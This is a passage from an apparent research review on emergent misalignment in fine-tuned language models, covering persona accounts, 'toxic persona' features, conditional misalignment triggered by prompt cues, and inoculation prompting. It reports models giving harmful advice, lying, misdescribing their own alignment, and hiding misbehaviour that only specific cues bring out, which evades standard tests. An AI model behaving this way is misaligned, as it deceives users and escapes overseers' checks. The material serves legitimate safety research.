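These cases show that many traits can spread, but they don't give a developer a way to estimate how far. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) looked for one by comparing how often a model shows a trait in the field it was trained on with how often it shows the trait elsewhere. They fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters: two Qwen models, a Llama, an OLMo and Falcon Mamba, which has a different architecture from the others. Some runs taught unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, and the tests also covered cooking, cybersecurity, home repairs and social life. Others taught sycophancy in law or medicine, with further tests in finance, security and sport. Varying the learning rate and other settings produced models that had learned the trait to very different degrees.

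Plotting one percentage against the other would usually give a curve, because rates can't go below 0% or above 100%. The probit transform removes these limits. It converts a rate p into the number z for which a share p of a standard bell curve lies below z. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes about 1.28 and 99% about 2.33. Mukherjee and colleagues then fitted a straight line to the transformed rates:

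z(elsewhere) = α + β × z(trained field)

The slope β measures how quickly the trait grows elsewhere as the model learns it in the trained field. If training only patched answers in that field, the rate elsewhere would stay the same and the line would be flat. If the field made no difference, α would be 0 and β would be 1, giving the line y = x.

The points from all five models fell close to one line for each pair of fields. R², the share of the variation the line accounts for, was at least 0.9 in all 14 of the main comparisons, and 0.97 for medical advice and home repairs. The slopes for unsafe advice generally lay between the two extremes. For example, when models trained on extreme sports answered medical questions, four of the slopes were between 0.39 and 0.66. OLMo's was 0.16, close to what the patching view predicts.

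A line that fits the models used to draw it may still fail on a new one, so Mukherjee and colleagues fitted it to four models at a time and predicted the fifth. An R² of 0 means that the prediction is no better than using the new model's own average, and a negative value means that it is worse. The median R² was 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe advice, where 7 of the 50 tests gave negative values. The typical error was about 10 percentage points for both traits. The predictions are accurate enough to warn a developer that a trait will spread, but too imprecise to show that a model is safe.

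All of the test fields also involve people asking for advice, so they are closer to the training data than a question about ruling the world is to insecure code. Unsafe advice is a much broader category than malice. Of 547,156 answers to medical and home-repair questions, 25.4% were graded unsafe under the main grading instructions, and 4.3% were graded misaligned under those of Betley and colleagues. The lines had similar slopes under both sets of instructions, so the pattern doesn't depend on which definition is used, but most of what spread was bad advice without obvious ill will.

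### Which layers the training changes

Mukherjee and colleagues tried to limit the spread with two kinds of regularisation, which restricts how much training can change the model. They varied the number of parameters LoRA adds, and they used weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero. These methods could reduce the spread, but mainly by making the model learn less of the trait in the trained field too. In the larger Qwen model, neither changed the slope by more than 0.13.

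Training only some of the layers had a larger effect. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and these models have 28 to 64. For unsafe advice, training only the last three layers gave a flatter line than training only the first three in all ten pairs of fields. The slope from medical advice to home repairs was 0.63 for the first three layers and 0.37 for the last three.

With an illustrative intercept of −0.5, both lines predict that a model giving unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions will also give them to about 31% of home-repair questions. The slope has no effect at this point because 50% converts to 0. At 90% on medical questions, the steeper line predicts about 62% for home repairs and the flatter one about 49%. At 10%, the order reverses, and the steeper line predicts about 10% and the flatter one 16%. A flatter line therefore limits the spread mainly when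 the model has learned the trait well.

The actual runs show the same pattern. Mukherjee and colleagues paired runs that had trained different layers but gave unsafe answers at nearly the same rate in the trained field. Across all 1,450 comparisons, the median rate of unsafe answers in other fields was only about 2 points lower when the last layers had been trained. It was 28 points lower in the 376 comparisons where both models gave unsafe answers at least half the time in the trained field.

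The researchers don't know why depth matters. They saw the same pattern in a Qwen model that learned to answer questions about Wikipedia passages when they tested it on other kinds of text and other languages, so the pattern isn't limited to bad behaviour. A developer who trains only the last layers might therefore also limit how far a useful skill spreads.

Sycophancy did not follow this pattern. Its points lay close to the line y = x whether the first or the last layers had changed, so a model that flattered users about law flattered them about as often in the other fields. This may be partly because the prompts are worded alike. In the published examples, users give their first name and then state a mistaken belief, which makes a legal question look a lot like a medical one. Sycophancy might spread less evenly if users expressed their mistakes differently in each field.

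## Is the change a change of persona?

Fine-tuned models have shown malice, flattery and nineteenth-century manners on subjects that their training data never covered. According to the persona account, this happens because fine-tuning changes which character the model writes as, and a character keeps its traits whatever the subject. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) is the fullest statement of this idea. All three work at Anthropic, and they do not claim that the idea is original.

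### From many characters to one

To predict the next word of a novel, a speech or an argument on a web forum, a model needs some grasp of what the people in it know, what they want and how they talk. So pretraining teaches it many characters, including real people, fictional villains and robots from films. On this account, post-training picks out and refines one of them, which Marks and colleagues call the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character.

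Each training example is then evidence about the Assistant. Marks and colleagues ask what sort of character would give that answer to that prompt, and predict that training on the example will make the Assistant more like that character. For example, someone who slips a security flaw into a stranger's code is probably not a competent, ethical assistant, and may be malicious or sarcastic.

Under Bayes' rule, such evidence can add up quickly. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model gives 97% probability to an honest Assistant, 2% to a careless one and 1% to a malicious one. The honest character leaves a flaw in 0.1% of programs, the careless one in 10% and the malicious one in 50%. After one flawed program, the probability of the malicious character rises to 63%, and after two it reaches 93%. But if the user had asked for a flaw, all three characters would have supplied one about equally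 often, and the probabilities would hardly change. This is consistent with Betley and colleagues' control, in which users explicitly requested insecure code.

If fine-tuning followed this rule exactly, far fewer than 6,000 examples would be enough to settle the model on one character. Yet after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code, GPT-4o still gave acceptable answers to most questions. Marks and colleagues also think it goes too far to treat fine-tuning as only this kind of updating.

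The persona account does explain some results that patching cannot. In one experiment that Marks and colleagues cite, researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant named Pangolin responds in German. The model wrote in German when told to respond as Pangolin, although the training data contained no examples of Pangolin doing so. Marks and colleagues also started a reply for Claude Opus 4 with an unfinished thought about hiding its secret goal, and the model completed it with "making paperclips", a stock goal in stories about AI takeover. They find it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged this goal.

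### How complete is the account?

Marks and colleagues are unsure whether fully understanding the Assistant would be enough to predict what an AI system does, and they describe a range of views. At one end is the "shoggoth" view, named after a monster, in which the network has its own alien goals and wears the Assistant as a mask. At the other end, the network is like an operating system that runs simulations, and any goals belong to the simulated characters.

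An intermediate possibility is that post-training creates a simple "router" that chooses between characters. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or Bob, who knows nothing after 2020. A developer trains the model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to have Alice lie, or it might learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it switches, the system misleads its users even though neither character is lying, so a developer who checked only the characters' honesty would miss the problem.

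Some observations count against the extreme views. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message that promised it a pleasant task if a coin landed heads and a harmful one if it landed tails. The message stopped just before the result, and the model continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of this test, the pretrained model behind Sonnet 4.5 was usually about equally likely to choose either result. So the Assistant's preferences can affect text that the Assistant isn't supposed to be writing, which should not happen if the model is purely a simulator of documents. Post-training also creates some new internal features, though in one study they made up less than 1% of the total. Marks and colleagues warn that features inherited from pretraining may be easier for researchers to interpret, which would make the evidence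 look more favourable to their account than it should.

They also discuss mistakes that few people would make, such as when Claude Haiku 4.5 denied that 3 + 5 = 8 and then took it back. Their best guess is that the network was trying to play the Assistant and did it badly. That may be right, but behaviour alone can hardly refute an account that attributes human-like behaviour to the character and everything else to bad acting. Experiments on the network's internal state test it better.

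### Features that behave like characters

At each layer, a language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations. A single number in the list rarely has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each list h as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary:

h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant, each d is a fixed direction, and each a is the strength of that direction in a given text. Training pushes most of the strengths to zero. Researchers call the directions features, and work out what each feature stands for by reading the texts in which it is strongest.

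Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations for pretraining text. They measured how strongly each feature activated on 44 test questions before and after the model was fine-tuned on bad answers, and selected the 1,000 features whose activation rose most. They then "steered" the original model with each of these features by adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the model's activations as it wrote.

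One of the ten features with the most control over misalignment activates most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Its activation began to rise when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still 0%.

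Six of the other nine features relate to such things as sarcasm, scathing reviews and understatement, so bad training data does not seem to select a single villainous persona. The obviously wrong answers strengthened a feature for sarcasm in fiction, and models trained on them gave more absurd replies. The subtly wrong answers strengthened the feature for understatement instead.

Wang and colleagues selected these features for their effect on misalignment, so it is unsurprising that they have one. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four open models and chose features whose descriptions mentioned things like manipulation, mockery or "uncensored" characters. About one in five of these caused misalignment when added, while control features, picked at random from those that fine-tuning had strengthened most, almost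 never did. Adding the strongest chosen feature, in Gemma 3 27B, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice.

Researchers can also find such directions without a dictionary. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes persona vectors, each the average activations for answers that show a trait minus the average for answers that don't. Adding the vector strengthens the trait, and subtracting the vector weakens it. Marks and colleagues point out that prompt instructions and fine-tuning shift activations along the same vectors, as expected if both select from the same set of characters.

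### Taking the persona out and putting it in

Wang and colleagues found their features by examining models that were already misaligned. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (July 2026), Mohammed Suhail B Nadaf looked for the persona before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf ran the same answer through Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt that described the speaker as careful. Because only the prompt changed, the difference in activations reflected who was supposed to be speaking. For each of four fields, Nadaf kept the four directions, out of a possible 5,120, that captured most of this difference. The directions for different fields overlapped 657 times as much as random directions would.

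Nadaf then removed this shared subspace from the activations at every step of fine-tuning. If the columns of U are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace, the operation is

h → h − UUᵀh

The model therefore had to learn from bad advice without using those directions. In other runs, Nadaf removed the subspace only after training, blocked it in the weight updates, or added it to a model that had not been trained on bad advice.

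| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Removed from activations during training | 0.0% | 27.7% without removal, 27.5% with a random subspace removed |
| Removed from activations after training | 36% fewer | Almost no change with a random subspace |
| Removed from the weight gradient | 26.6% | 26.7% without removal |
| Added to the untouched model | Up to 45.4% | None with a random direction |

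This is the best causal evidence for the persona account, because the subspace existed before the bad training and random subspaces had no such effect. But removing it during training also stopped the model from learning to give bad advice in the trained field, where its score for doing so fell from 0.902 to 0. Nadaf can't tell whether the operation removed a malicious character or the ability to play any bad character, including a reckless adviser. These results all come from one model that had already gone through post-training, so we don't know whether pretraining created the subspace.

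The gradient version may have failed because blocking the gradient only stops certain weights from learning to write directly into the subspace. Later layers may already write into it, and they can do so more strongly when training changes their input. The two versions also trained different sets of weights, so they are not exactly comparable.

Nadaf contrasts two explanations of why training on bad data changes a model's other behaviour. The model may treat the data as evidence about its author, or the training may happen to push on directions that also affect other behaviour. Nadaf compared the first training step on insecure code with the first step on the same code presented as teaching material. Without the teaching context, the code pushed the model further towards misaligned answers on 69% of groups of test prompts, which favours the first explanation. But the difference was only about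 7% of the push that both versions shared, and ordinary chat data pushed slightly harder than insecure code.

After 375 steps, the models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the teaching version 4.5% to 8.0%. If apparent intent matters as much as the persona account implies, the models trained on insecure code should have had the higher rates. The result suggests that most of what changes a small model's behavior in training has little to do with intent. But the rates are low and the model is fairly small, so the result does not overturn the much larger difference that Betley and colleagues found in GPT-4o.

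### Why the broad lesson is easier to learn

A model trained on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice only about medicine, or to give it more broadly. Soligo and colleagues (2026) argue that the broad solution fits the data more efficiently and more stably, so training finds it first. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) summarise this by saying that the broad solution is easier for the optimiser.

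The linear model of fine-tuning shows how this can happen. Suppose every request has a shared feature of strength 1, and medical requests also have a feature of strength 0.5. Training has to raise the score for bad advice by 1 on medical requests. This would require adding 2 to the medical weight alone, because that feature is weak, or 1 to the shared weight alone. Gradient descent instead adds 0.8 to the shared weight and 0.4 to the medical one, which moves the weights a shorter straight-line distance (about 0.89). This also raises the score for bad advice by 0.8 on every other subject.

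A developer could force the model to learn the narrow solution by penalising changes on other subjects. But if the developer then removes the penalty and continues training with weight decay, the model drifts back towards the broad solution, which needs smaller weights. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) describes tests of several methods, including a KL penalty and the addition of safe data, but none kept the misalignment entirely narrow.

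A persona could be the shared feature. Marks and colleagues argue that networks tend to reuse what they already have, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones for different animals, so a model that can already simulate a bad adviser needs to learn little to become one. But this efficiency argument applies to any strong shared feature, including a tone of voice or the general form of a request for advice. It can explain why the change is broad, but it doesn't show that the change is one of persona.

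Nadaf also tested a version of the argument in which the pretrained weights can move along some direction without raising the model's loss, but found no such direction. The loss curved about seven times as sharply along the persona directions in the weights as along random ones.

### Did training change the character or damage the cast?

The model might also lose some of its ability to keep characters distinct. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) tested this in May by having GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models play 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants. Each character answered 30 questions about moral values ten times, on a scale from 0 to 5.

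GPT-4o gave a rating of 0 or 5 in 19% of its answers before fine-tuning and in 73% after training on insecure code, so its characters had become much less nuanced. Repeated answers by the same character also agreed less. Across the four models, the measure of consistency fell by 75% on average. But fine-tuning on secure code also raised GPT-4o's share of extreme ratings, to 48%, and cut the models' average consistency by 60%. Much of the damage therefore comes from fine-tuning on code, whether or not the code is insecure.

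A loss of ability doesn't explain the rest. None of the four models did detectably worse on MMLU, and GPT-4o made no mistakes in 300 trials of a simple task that required answers in the same format.

Costa and Vicente also looked inside one of the Qwen models. For 1,000 characters, they measured how the activations varied and calculated the participation ratio, which estimates how many independent directions the variation uses. If λᵢ is the variance along direction i, the ratio is

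(Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

The ratio is 4 when variance is equal along four directions, and about 1.9 when one of the four has 70% of the variance and the others have 10% each. Training on insecure code lowered the ratio in the last layer by 10.5%, about 7 percentage points more than training on secure code did. Averaged over all 94 layers, the difference was only about half a percentage point, and there was one training run for each kind of code.

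Fine-tuning can both shift a model towards a worse character and blur all its characters, as Costa and Vicente acknowledge. Blurring alone might make a model erratic, but it is less clear why the errors would so often be malicious. Blurring could explain why the fine-tuned models don't closely match a toxic character. The original models gave low ratings to care and fairness when they played one, but most of the models trained on insecure code still rated both highly.

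### Markers, formats and distance

The Piggyback Hypothesis, which Jiachen Zhao and colleagues proposed in June 2026, would explain how a new behaviour spreads beyond the training examples without a change of persona. Chat models receive every conversation in a fixed template, with special markers that show where each turn begins, so the same markers appear in every training example and every later question. If training attaches the new behaviour to the markers, the behaviour will appear wherever the markers do. In the linear model, the markers would be the shared feature.

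Villegas-Suarez and colleagues mention that a method based on this idea can reduce misalignment from harmful data, so template markers probably cause part of the effect. But they can't explain every broad trait, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 always changed the subject when Marks and colleagues gave it the start of a document on making anthrax without any chat template. That trait came from full post-training, though, and the effects of narrow fine-tuning may depend more on the markers.

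Li, Dai and colleagues make a related case against the persona account. Their fine-tuned models became less malicious as prompts moved away from the training data, but an ordinary model instructed to be evil showed no such trend. A model that had switched entirely to an evil character should have resembled the instructed one. A defender of the persona account can reply that fine-tuning only makes the character more likely, especially on prompts close to the training data. But then we would use similarity to the training data to predict where the misalignment appears, and the character only to describe what the misalignment is like.

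They also tested whether different kinds of bad data push a model in the same internal direction. In an OLMo model, the directions for bad medical advice and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The similarity between the directions for bad medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned.

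This limits one of Nadaf's findings. The misaligned models that Nadaf compared shared a direction at 0.90, but they were all trained on medical, financial and sports advice in the same question-and-answer format, so some of that agreement may come from the format. But Nadaf's subspace from the original model included code, and that part fitted the shared core nearly as well as the others.

### Harmful models that call themselves good

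If training installs a character, the model's description of itself should presumably change too. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reported an early result consistent with this, in which models trained on wrong trivia answers rated their own misalignment at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.04 for the original models.

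Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found that whether a model fine-tuned on harmful data identifies as misaligned depends on the dataset. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on six harmful datasets and asked each model 150 times whether a description of an aligned AI or a misaligned AI fitted it better. Models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice chose the misaligned AI at least 96% of the time. Models trained on insecure code, security advice or legal advice chose the aligned AI every time.

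The second group did not behave well. When Weckauff and colleagues took the worst of ten answers to each question, the security model was harmful on 97% of questions and the legal model on 92%, compared with 65% for the insecure-code model. They also showed each model one of its own answers beside an invented alternative and asked which it was more likely to give. The insecure-code model picked its own harmless answers 97% of the time but its own harmful ones only 14%. The financial model picked its own harmful answers 99% of the time.

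The persona account could describe the first group as playing an open villain and the second as playing a villain who lies or doesn't know what it is, but it would have fitted the opposite result just as well. Weckauff and colleagues suggest that some data strengthens the traits behind harmful conduct without much affecting those behind self-description. In a preliminary analysis, the internal directions for these two sets of traits were nearly perpendicular, so what looks like one character may be several traits that training can change separately.

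### Saying what the model does not believe

The persona account fits the evidence on false statements better. Marks and colleagues advise developers who want to keep a system prompt secret not to train a model to deny having one, because that would teach it to play a character who is willing to lie. In experiments published in November 2026, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers with no harmful content about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, sorted into five levels of wrongness. In mathematics, the misalignment rate was 4% at the mildest level and over 60% at the most extreme. After training, the model stated the wrong answers, but in multiple-choice questions it still assigned more probability to the true ones.

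Answers that are more wrong are also stranger, so a second experiment compared two ways of teaching a model the same false fact. One dataset came from a model instructed to assert the fact and never acknowledge that it was false. The other came from a model given a coherent story about a world in which the fact was true. The instructions and the story were deleted before training. The story version caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. It also left the trained model with less belief in the truth, as measured by a probe of its activations. Among the instructed versions, misalignment correlated closely with how much belief in the truth survived training.

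This makes sense if the model learns something about the speaker from each answer, since a sincere mistake and a lie can use the same words. It also means the evidence in an example depends on what the model already believes, which a person reading the dataset can't see. But the two datasets also differed in wording, and the researchers measured surviving belief rather than setting it directly, so it may not be the cause.

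Persona vectors distinguished the false datasets from the true ones but did not predict how much harm each false dataset would do. Both false datasets scored higher than the true ones on hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness, but they scored about the same as each other, even though one caused more misalignment.

### Why villain stories are not enough

If misaligned personas come from pretraining, fine-tuning on the kind of text they were learned from might bring them out. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web pages for the ones that most strongly activated their misalignment features, and found many about villains, domination and manipulation. They had a model write a matching user request for each page, then trained on the page, lightly cleaned up, as the assistant's answer. The highest misalignment rate in any run was 4.6%, and about a third of the answers in that run were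 incoherent.

GPT-4o-mini then wrote new questions and answers inspired by the same pages. Training on 1,000 of these produced misaligned answers up to 10.8% of the time and few incoherent ones. Questions and answers inspired by random pages had less effect, so content still mattered. For Gemma 3 27B at the highest learning rate, the misalignment rate was 4.0% with random pages and 10.4% with the selected ones.

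Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches an existing persona to the assistant's role, which a story about a villain doesn't do. A blog post pasted in as an answer is also poor evidence that the assistant is wicked, since it mostly suggests that the assistant outputs blog posts. Vetter and colleagues leave open whether the format or the machine-written phrasing causes the misalignment. Zhang and colleagues got misalignment from human-written forum answers, which points towards the format.

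### Where "persona" predicts and where it redescribes

Gupta and colleagues ask researchers to match their evidence to the kind of claim they make, because a claim about behaviour needs less support than one about its internal cause. By that standard, there is good evidence that broad features, some of which respond to who is speaking, exist before harmful fine-tuning and help cause the misalignment that follows. The steering and removal experiments would be hard to explain if fine-tuning patched each answer separately. The word "persona" is also useful when it helps us predict results, such as that lies should do more damage than sincere mistakes.

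The persona explanation explains much less when someone picks the character after seeing the results. Insecure code could come from a villain, a joker or an incompetent programmer, and these characters would answer a question about marriage very differently. To predict the answer, we would need to know what probability the model assigns to each character, and nobody has measured that. Our intuitions about character are a poor substitute, judging by how badly machine-learning researchers guessed the effects of Ye and colleagues' datasets.

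The account also doesn't yet let us predict how strongly particular examples will affect a model. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* reports that training on one 5% of the harmful examples can produce misalignment rates of up to 60%, while training on another 5% produces only 20%. Yet all of those examples are bad advice that a reader would probably attribute to much the same character.

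## When does a trained behaviour stay tied to its training context?

The persona account also leaves open in which contexts a new character will appear. Dubiński and colleagues found models that gave almost no bad answers to the standard test questions, but many when the prompt contained a cue from the training data, such as an instruction to format the answer as Python. They call this conditional misalignment. If fine-tuning had simply made the models' character worse, the bad answers should have appeared whatever the prompt looked like. The patching view doesn't fit either, because it predicts a narrow fault, and with the cue present the models gave harmful answers on subjects the training data didn't cover.

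### Bad examples diluted with good ones

Bad examples that slip into a developer's training data will usually sit among many good ones. Dubiński and colleagues imitated this by fine-tuning GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on ordinary helpful chat mixed, in various proportions, with the insecure code from the original study of emergent misalignment. They asked the models the eight standard questions with no system prompt, and again with a system prompt telling the model to fill in a template and give its answer as a Python string.

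| Model | Insecure code in the mix | Misaligned, no system prompt | Misaligned, coding prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

GPT-4o trained only on insecure code gives misaligned answers to these questions about 20% of the time, but replacing a tenth of the code with ordinary chat was enough for it to pass the standard test. With the coding prompt, more than a fifth of the answers were still misaligned even when four fifths of the code had been replaced. Results for individual questions were less regular than the averages. On some questions, the misalignment rate peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code and then fell as the share rose. The researchers trained extra models to check this pattern and found it again.

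In a second experiment the good and bad examples were much more alike. All were recipes, and a recipe contained a poisonous ingredient only if the dish contained fish. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions and did as well as the original GPT-4o on a truthfulness test that didn't mention fish. But 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 4.3% when the question was about making a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 1.4% when it was about choosing historical guests for a seafood dinner. The model seems to have linked bad behaviour with the sea in general, since making money from shipping has nothing to do with recipes.

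### Does benign training afterwards repair the model?

OpenAI's results on repair look more encouraging. Wang and colleagues repaired the insecure-code model with 120 examples of secure code and, separately, with a similar amount of correct health advice. After the health advice, only 0.5% of the model's answers were misaligned. But on a wider set of tests, some kinds of bad behaviour hadn't fully returned to normal when training stopped. The model repaired with health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that training in another field mainly suppresses the spread of misalignment, while training in the same field comes closer to undoing what the model learned from the insecure code.

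Dubiński and colleagues tried the same order of training, with up to 10,000 examples of benign chat after the insecure code. After this training, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. Under the coding prompt, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0% for a GPT-4o never trained on the insecure code. That is about ten of 2,400 answers, from eight questions answered 100 times each in three training runs.

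The remaining effect is real but small, far below the 22.3% that remained after mixing benign chat with the insecure code. OpenAI's optimism is therefore mostly justified for this model and this cue. The harder problem is that a developer who doesn't know which examples were bad is unlikely to guess which cue to test.

### Why a cue brings the behaviour back

*ContextLift* (Mai and Kaczér, 2026) attributes conditional misalignment to a spurious correlation. Suppose a developer trains a model on bad legal advice and adds ordinary safety data, meaning everyday requests with good answers. Legal situations then appear only with bad answers, so the model can predict from the situation alone whether the answer should be good or bad.

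In the linear model of fine-tuning, suppose each prompt has two features, whether it describes a legal situation and whether it asks for legal advice. Both are 1 in the bad examples and 0 in the safety data. Training has to raise the score for a bad answer to 1 on the bad examples and keep it at 0 on the safety data. Gradient descent starting from zero gives each feature a weight of 0.5. A question about boredom then scores 0, but it scores 0.5 if the user first mentions a dispute with a landlord. More safety data of the same kind changes nothing, because its score is already 0. But adding a single good answer to a non-legal question that follows a legal situation lowers the situation's weight to 0 and raises the request's weight to 1.

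Mai and Kaczér's remedy adds the missing kind of example. They copy sentences from the training prompts in which users describe their situation and attach them to ordinary safety examples, without changing the good answers. They tested this on Qwen2.5-7B with bad advice in three fields. The table shows how often the model gave misaligned answers to the eight standard questions when one sentence about the field preceded each question.

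| Data added to the bad advice | Security | Legal | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4% | 69.5% | 75.3% |
| Ordinary safety data | 18.9% | 41.9% | 58.2% |
| Half with everyday situations attached | 6.0% | 15.3% | 22.3% |
| Half with situations from the training prompts | 2.6% | 6.1% | 12.8% |

The first row is somewhat inflated, because about 40% of those answers were incoherent and didn't count. In tests without the extra sentence, training on ordinary safety data reduced misalignment from 34–38% to 1.9–5.6%, so a standard test would have missed most of the problem.

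Everyday situations accounted for much of the remedy's effect, although they had no connection with law, medicine or security. The model had apparently learned, in part, to give a bad answer whenever a description of a situation came before the request. With the full remedy, it still gave bad advice on at least 92.9% of questions within the trained field. This is the kind of local behaviour the patching view describes, but producing it required specially built data, which protects only against cues in the training prompts.

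Behaviour that is appropriate in its training context can also spread to contexts where it does harm. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describes fine-tuning models on examples that were all acceptable in their own setting, then testing the models in settings where the same behaviour is inappropriate. A developer checking the examples one at a time would have found nothing wrong with them, but on gender equality, misalignment rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%.

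### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

Betley and colleagues trained control models on insecure code that users had requested for teaching, and this context once seemed to prevent misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues retested such models with a similar note around each question, saying that the user was preparing class materials and had a legitimate purpose. With the note, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, compared with almost never without it. A GPT-4.1 trained on secure code gave almost none in either case. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time with the note, so the original finding about that model largely stands.

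Inoculation prompting turns the same idea into a technique. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues add a short system prompt that asks for the unwanted behaviour to the training examples, then leave it out when they test the model. In their simplest case, every training answer is in Spanish and in capital letters. If the training prompt says "You always speak in Spanish", the finished model answers in English, in capital letters.

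Researchers think the instruction works by making the behaviour less surprising, because supervised fine-tuning pushes hardest on improbable tokens. Suppose the training answers are in Spanish and in capitals, but the instruction mentions only Spanish. If the instruction raises the model's chance of starting in Spanish from 1% to 95%, the push towards Spanish falls from 0.99 to 0.05. Training then changes little about the model's use of Spanish, so little can spread to prompts without the instruction. The capitals are still improbable, so they get nearly the full push.

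Dubiński and colleagues found that harmless-looking prompts can bring the behaviour back. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." Telling the trained model that it was "a maximally truth-seeking AI" or "a direct, honest assistant" then produced misaligned answers. The same prompts had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

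The Hitler dataset gave a more extreme result. Its questions share an unusual answer format, and a model trained on them without inoculation says its name is Hitler 31% of the time when a question uses that format. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated ten models with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a system prompt, seven of them gave the name at most 1% of the time. When the inoculation prompt was put back, the nine models that inoculation had worked on gave the name almost every time, so inoculation had made the behaviour stronger under this prompt. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" brought it back at substantial rates. "When roleplaying, be funny!" had no effect in some training runs and produced a rate of 90% in others. A second inoculation prompt, which mentioned well-known people of the twentieth century, worked much better, and only very similar wordings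 reversed its effect.

In these experiments, the models learned to imitate answers from other sources. To test whether on-policy training would help, the researchers trained copies of GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, under a prompt that asked for them. Some copies learned from GPT-4.1's own wrong answers (on-policy) and others from Qwen3-32B's (off-policy). With the training prompt restored, 11.6% of the on-policy models' answers to the standard questions were misaligned, compared with 21.6% for the off-policy models. Prompts with a similar or opposite meaning no longer triggered any misalignment in the on-policy models. DeepSeek-V3.1 also benefited from on-policy training, but Qwen3-32B did not.

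Including written reasoning in the training answers also reduced DeepSeek's misalignment under the training prompt, from 18.4% to 3.1%. The rate still fell to 6.3% when the researchers deleted the reasoning and kept only the final answers that followed it, so the reasoning text accounts for only part of the reduction.

### Which prompts bring the behaviour back?

The wording of a prompt is a poor predictor of whether it will work as a trigger. In one case, Tan and colleagues inoculated a model against misalignment with "You are a malicious, evil assistant," but the prompt "You write secure code" brought the misalignment back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for a better predictor inside the network. They recorded the model's internal state just before it began to answer, under many system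 prompts, and compared it with the average state for the inoculated training examples.

Kwon and colleagues' inoculated Qwen 7B models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with an empty system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the inoculation prompt. Prompts that put the network in a state closer to its training state tended to produce more misalignment. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put the prompts in the same order, was 0.89 in the 7B model and 0.77 in a 14B one. Similarity of meaning, as judged by a separate text model, correlated less strongly with misalignment, at 0.67 and 0.51. For a harmless trait, writing in capitals, the correlation was about 0.9 in both models using similarity of network state and slightly negative using similarity of meaning. Kwon and colleagues caution that a correlation doesn't show that the similar state causes the behaviour to return.

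This supports a version of local patching in which prompts count as similar if the network represents them similarly. It would also explain why people are bad at guessing which prompts trigger the behaviour. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports a similar problem when inoculation is done earlier in training with an invented marker word. Prompts that negated the training instruction, or replaced the marker with an English synonym, often still produced misbehaviour, though the strength of the effect varied between runs.

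A short round of further training can remove much of this sensitivity. Gautam and Shah collected about 200 good answers that inoculated models gave without the inoculation prompt, then trained the models to give the same answers with the prompt present. For models trained on reckless advice about extreme sports, misalignment under the inoculation prompt fell from 28.9–40.4% to nearly zero, and reworded prompts brought out misalignment at most 3% of the time. The same amount of ordinary instruction data had a much weaker effect, so the gain didn't come from extra training alone. For models trained on medical and financial advice, a blunt instruction to be malicious and evil still brought out misalignment.

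### How much comes from changing the prompt?

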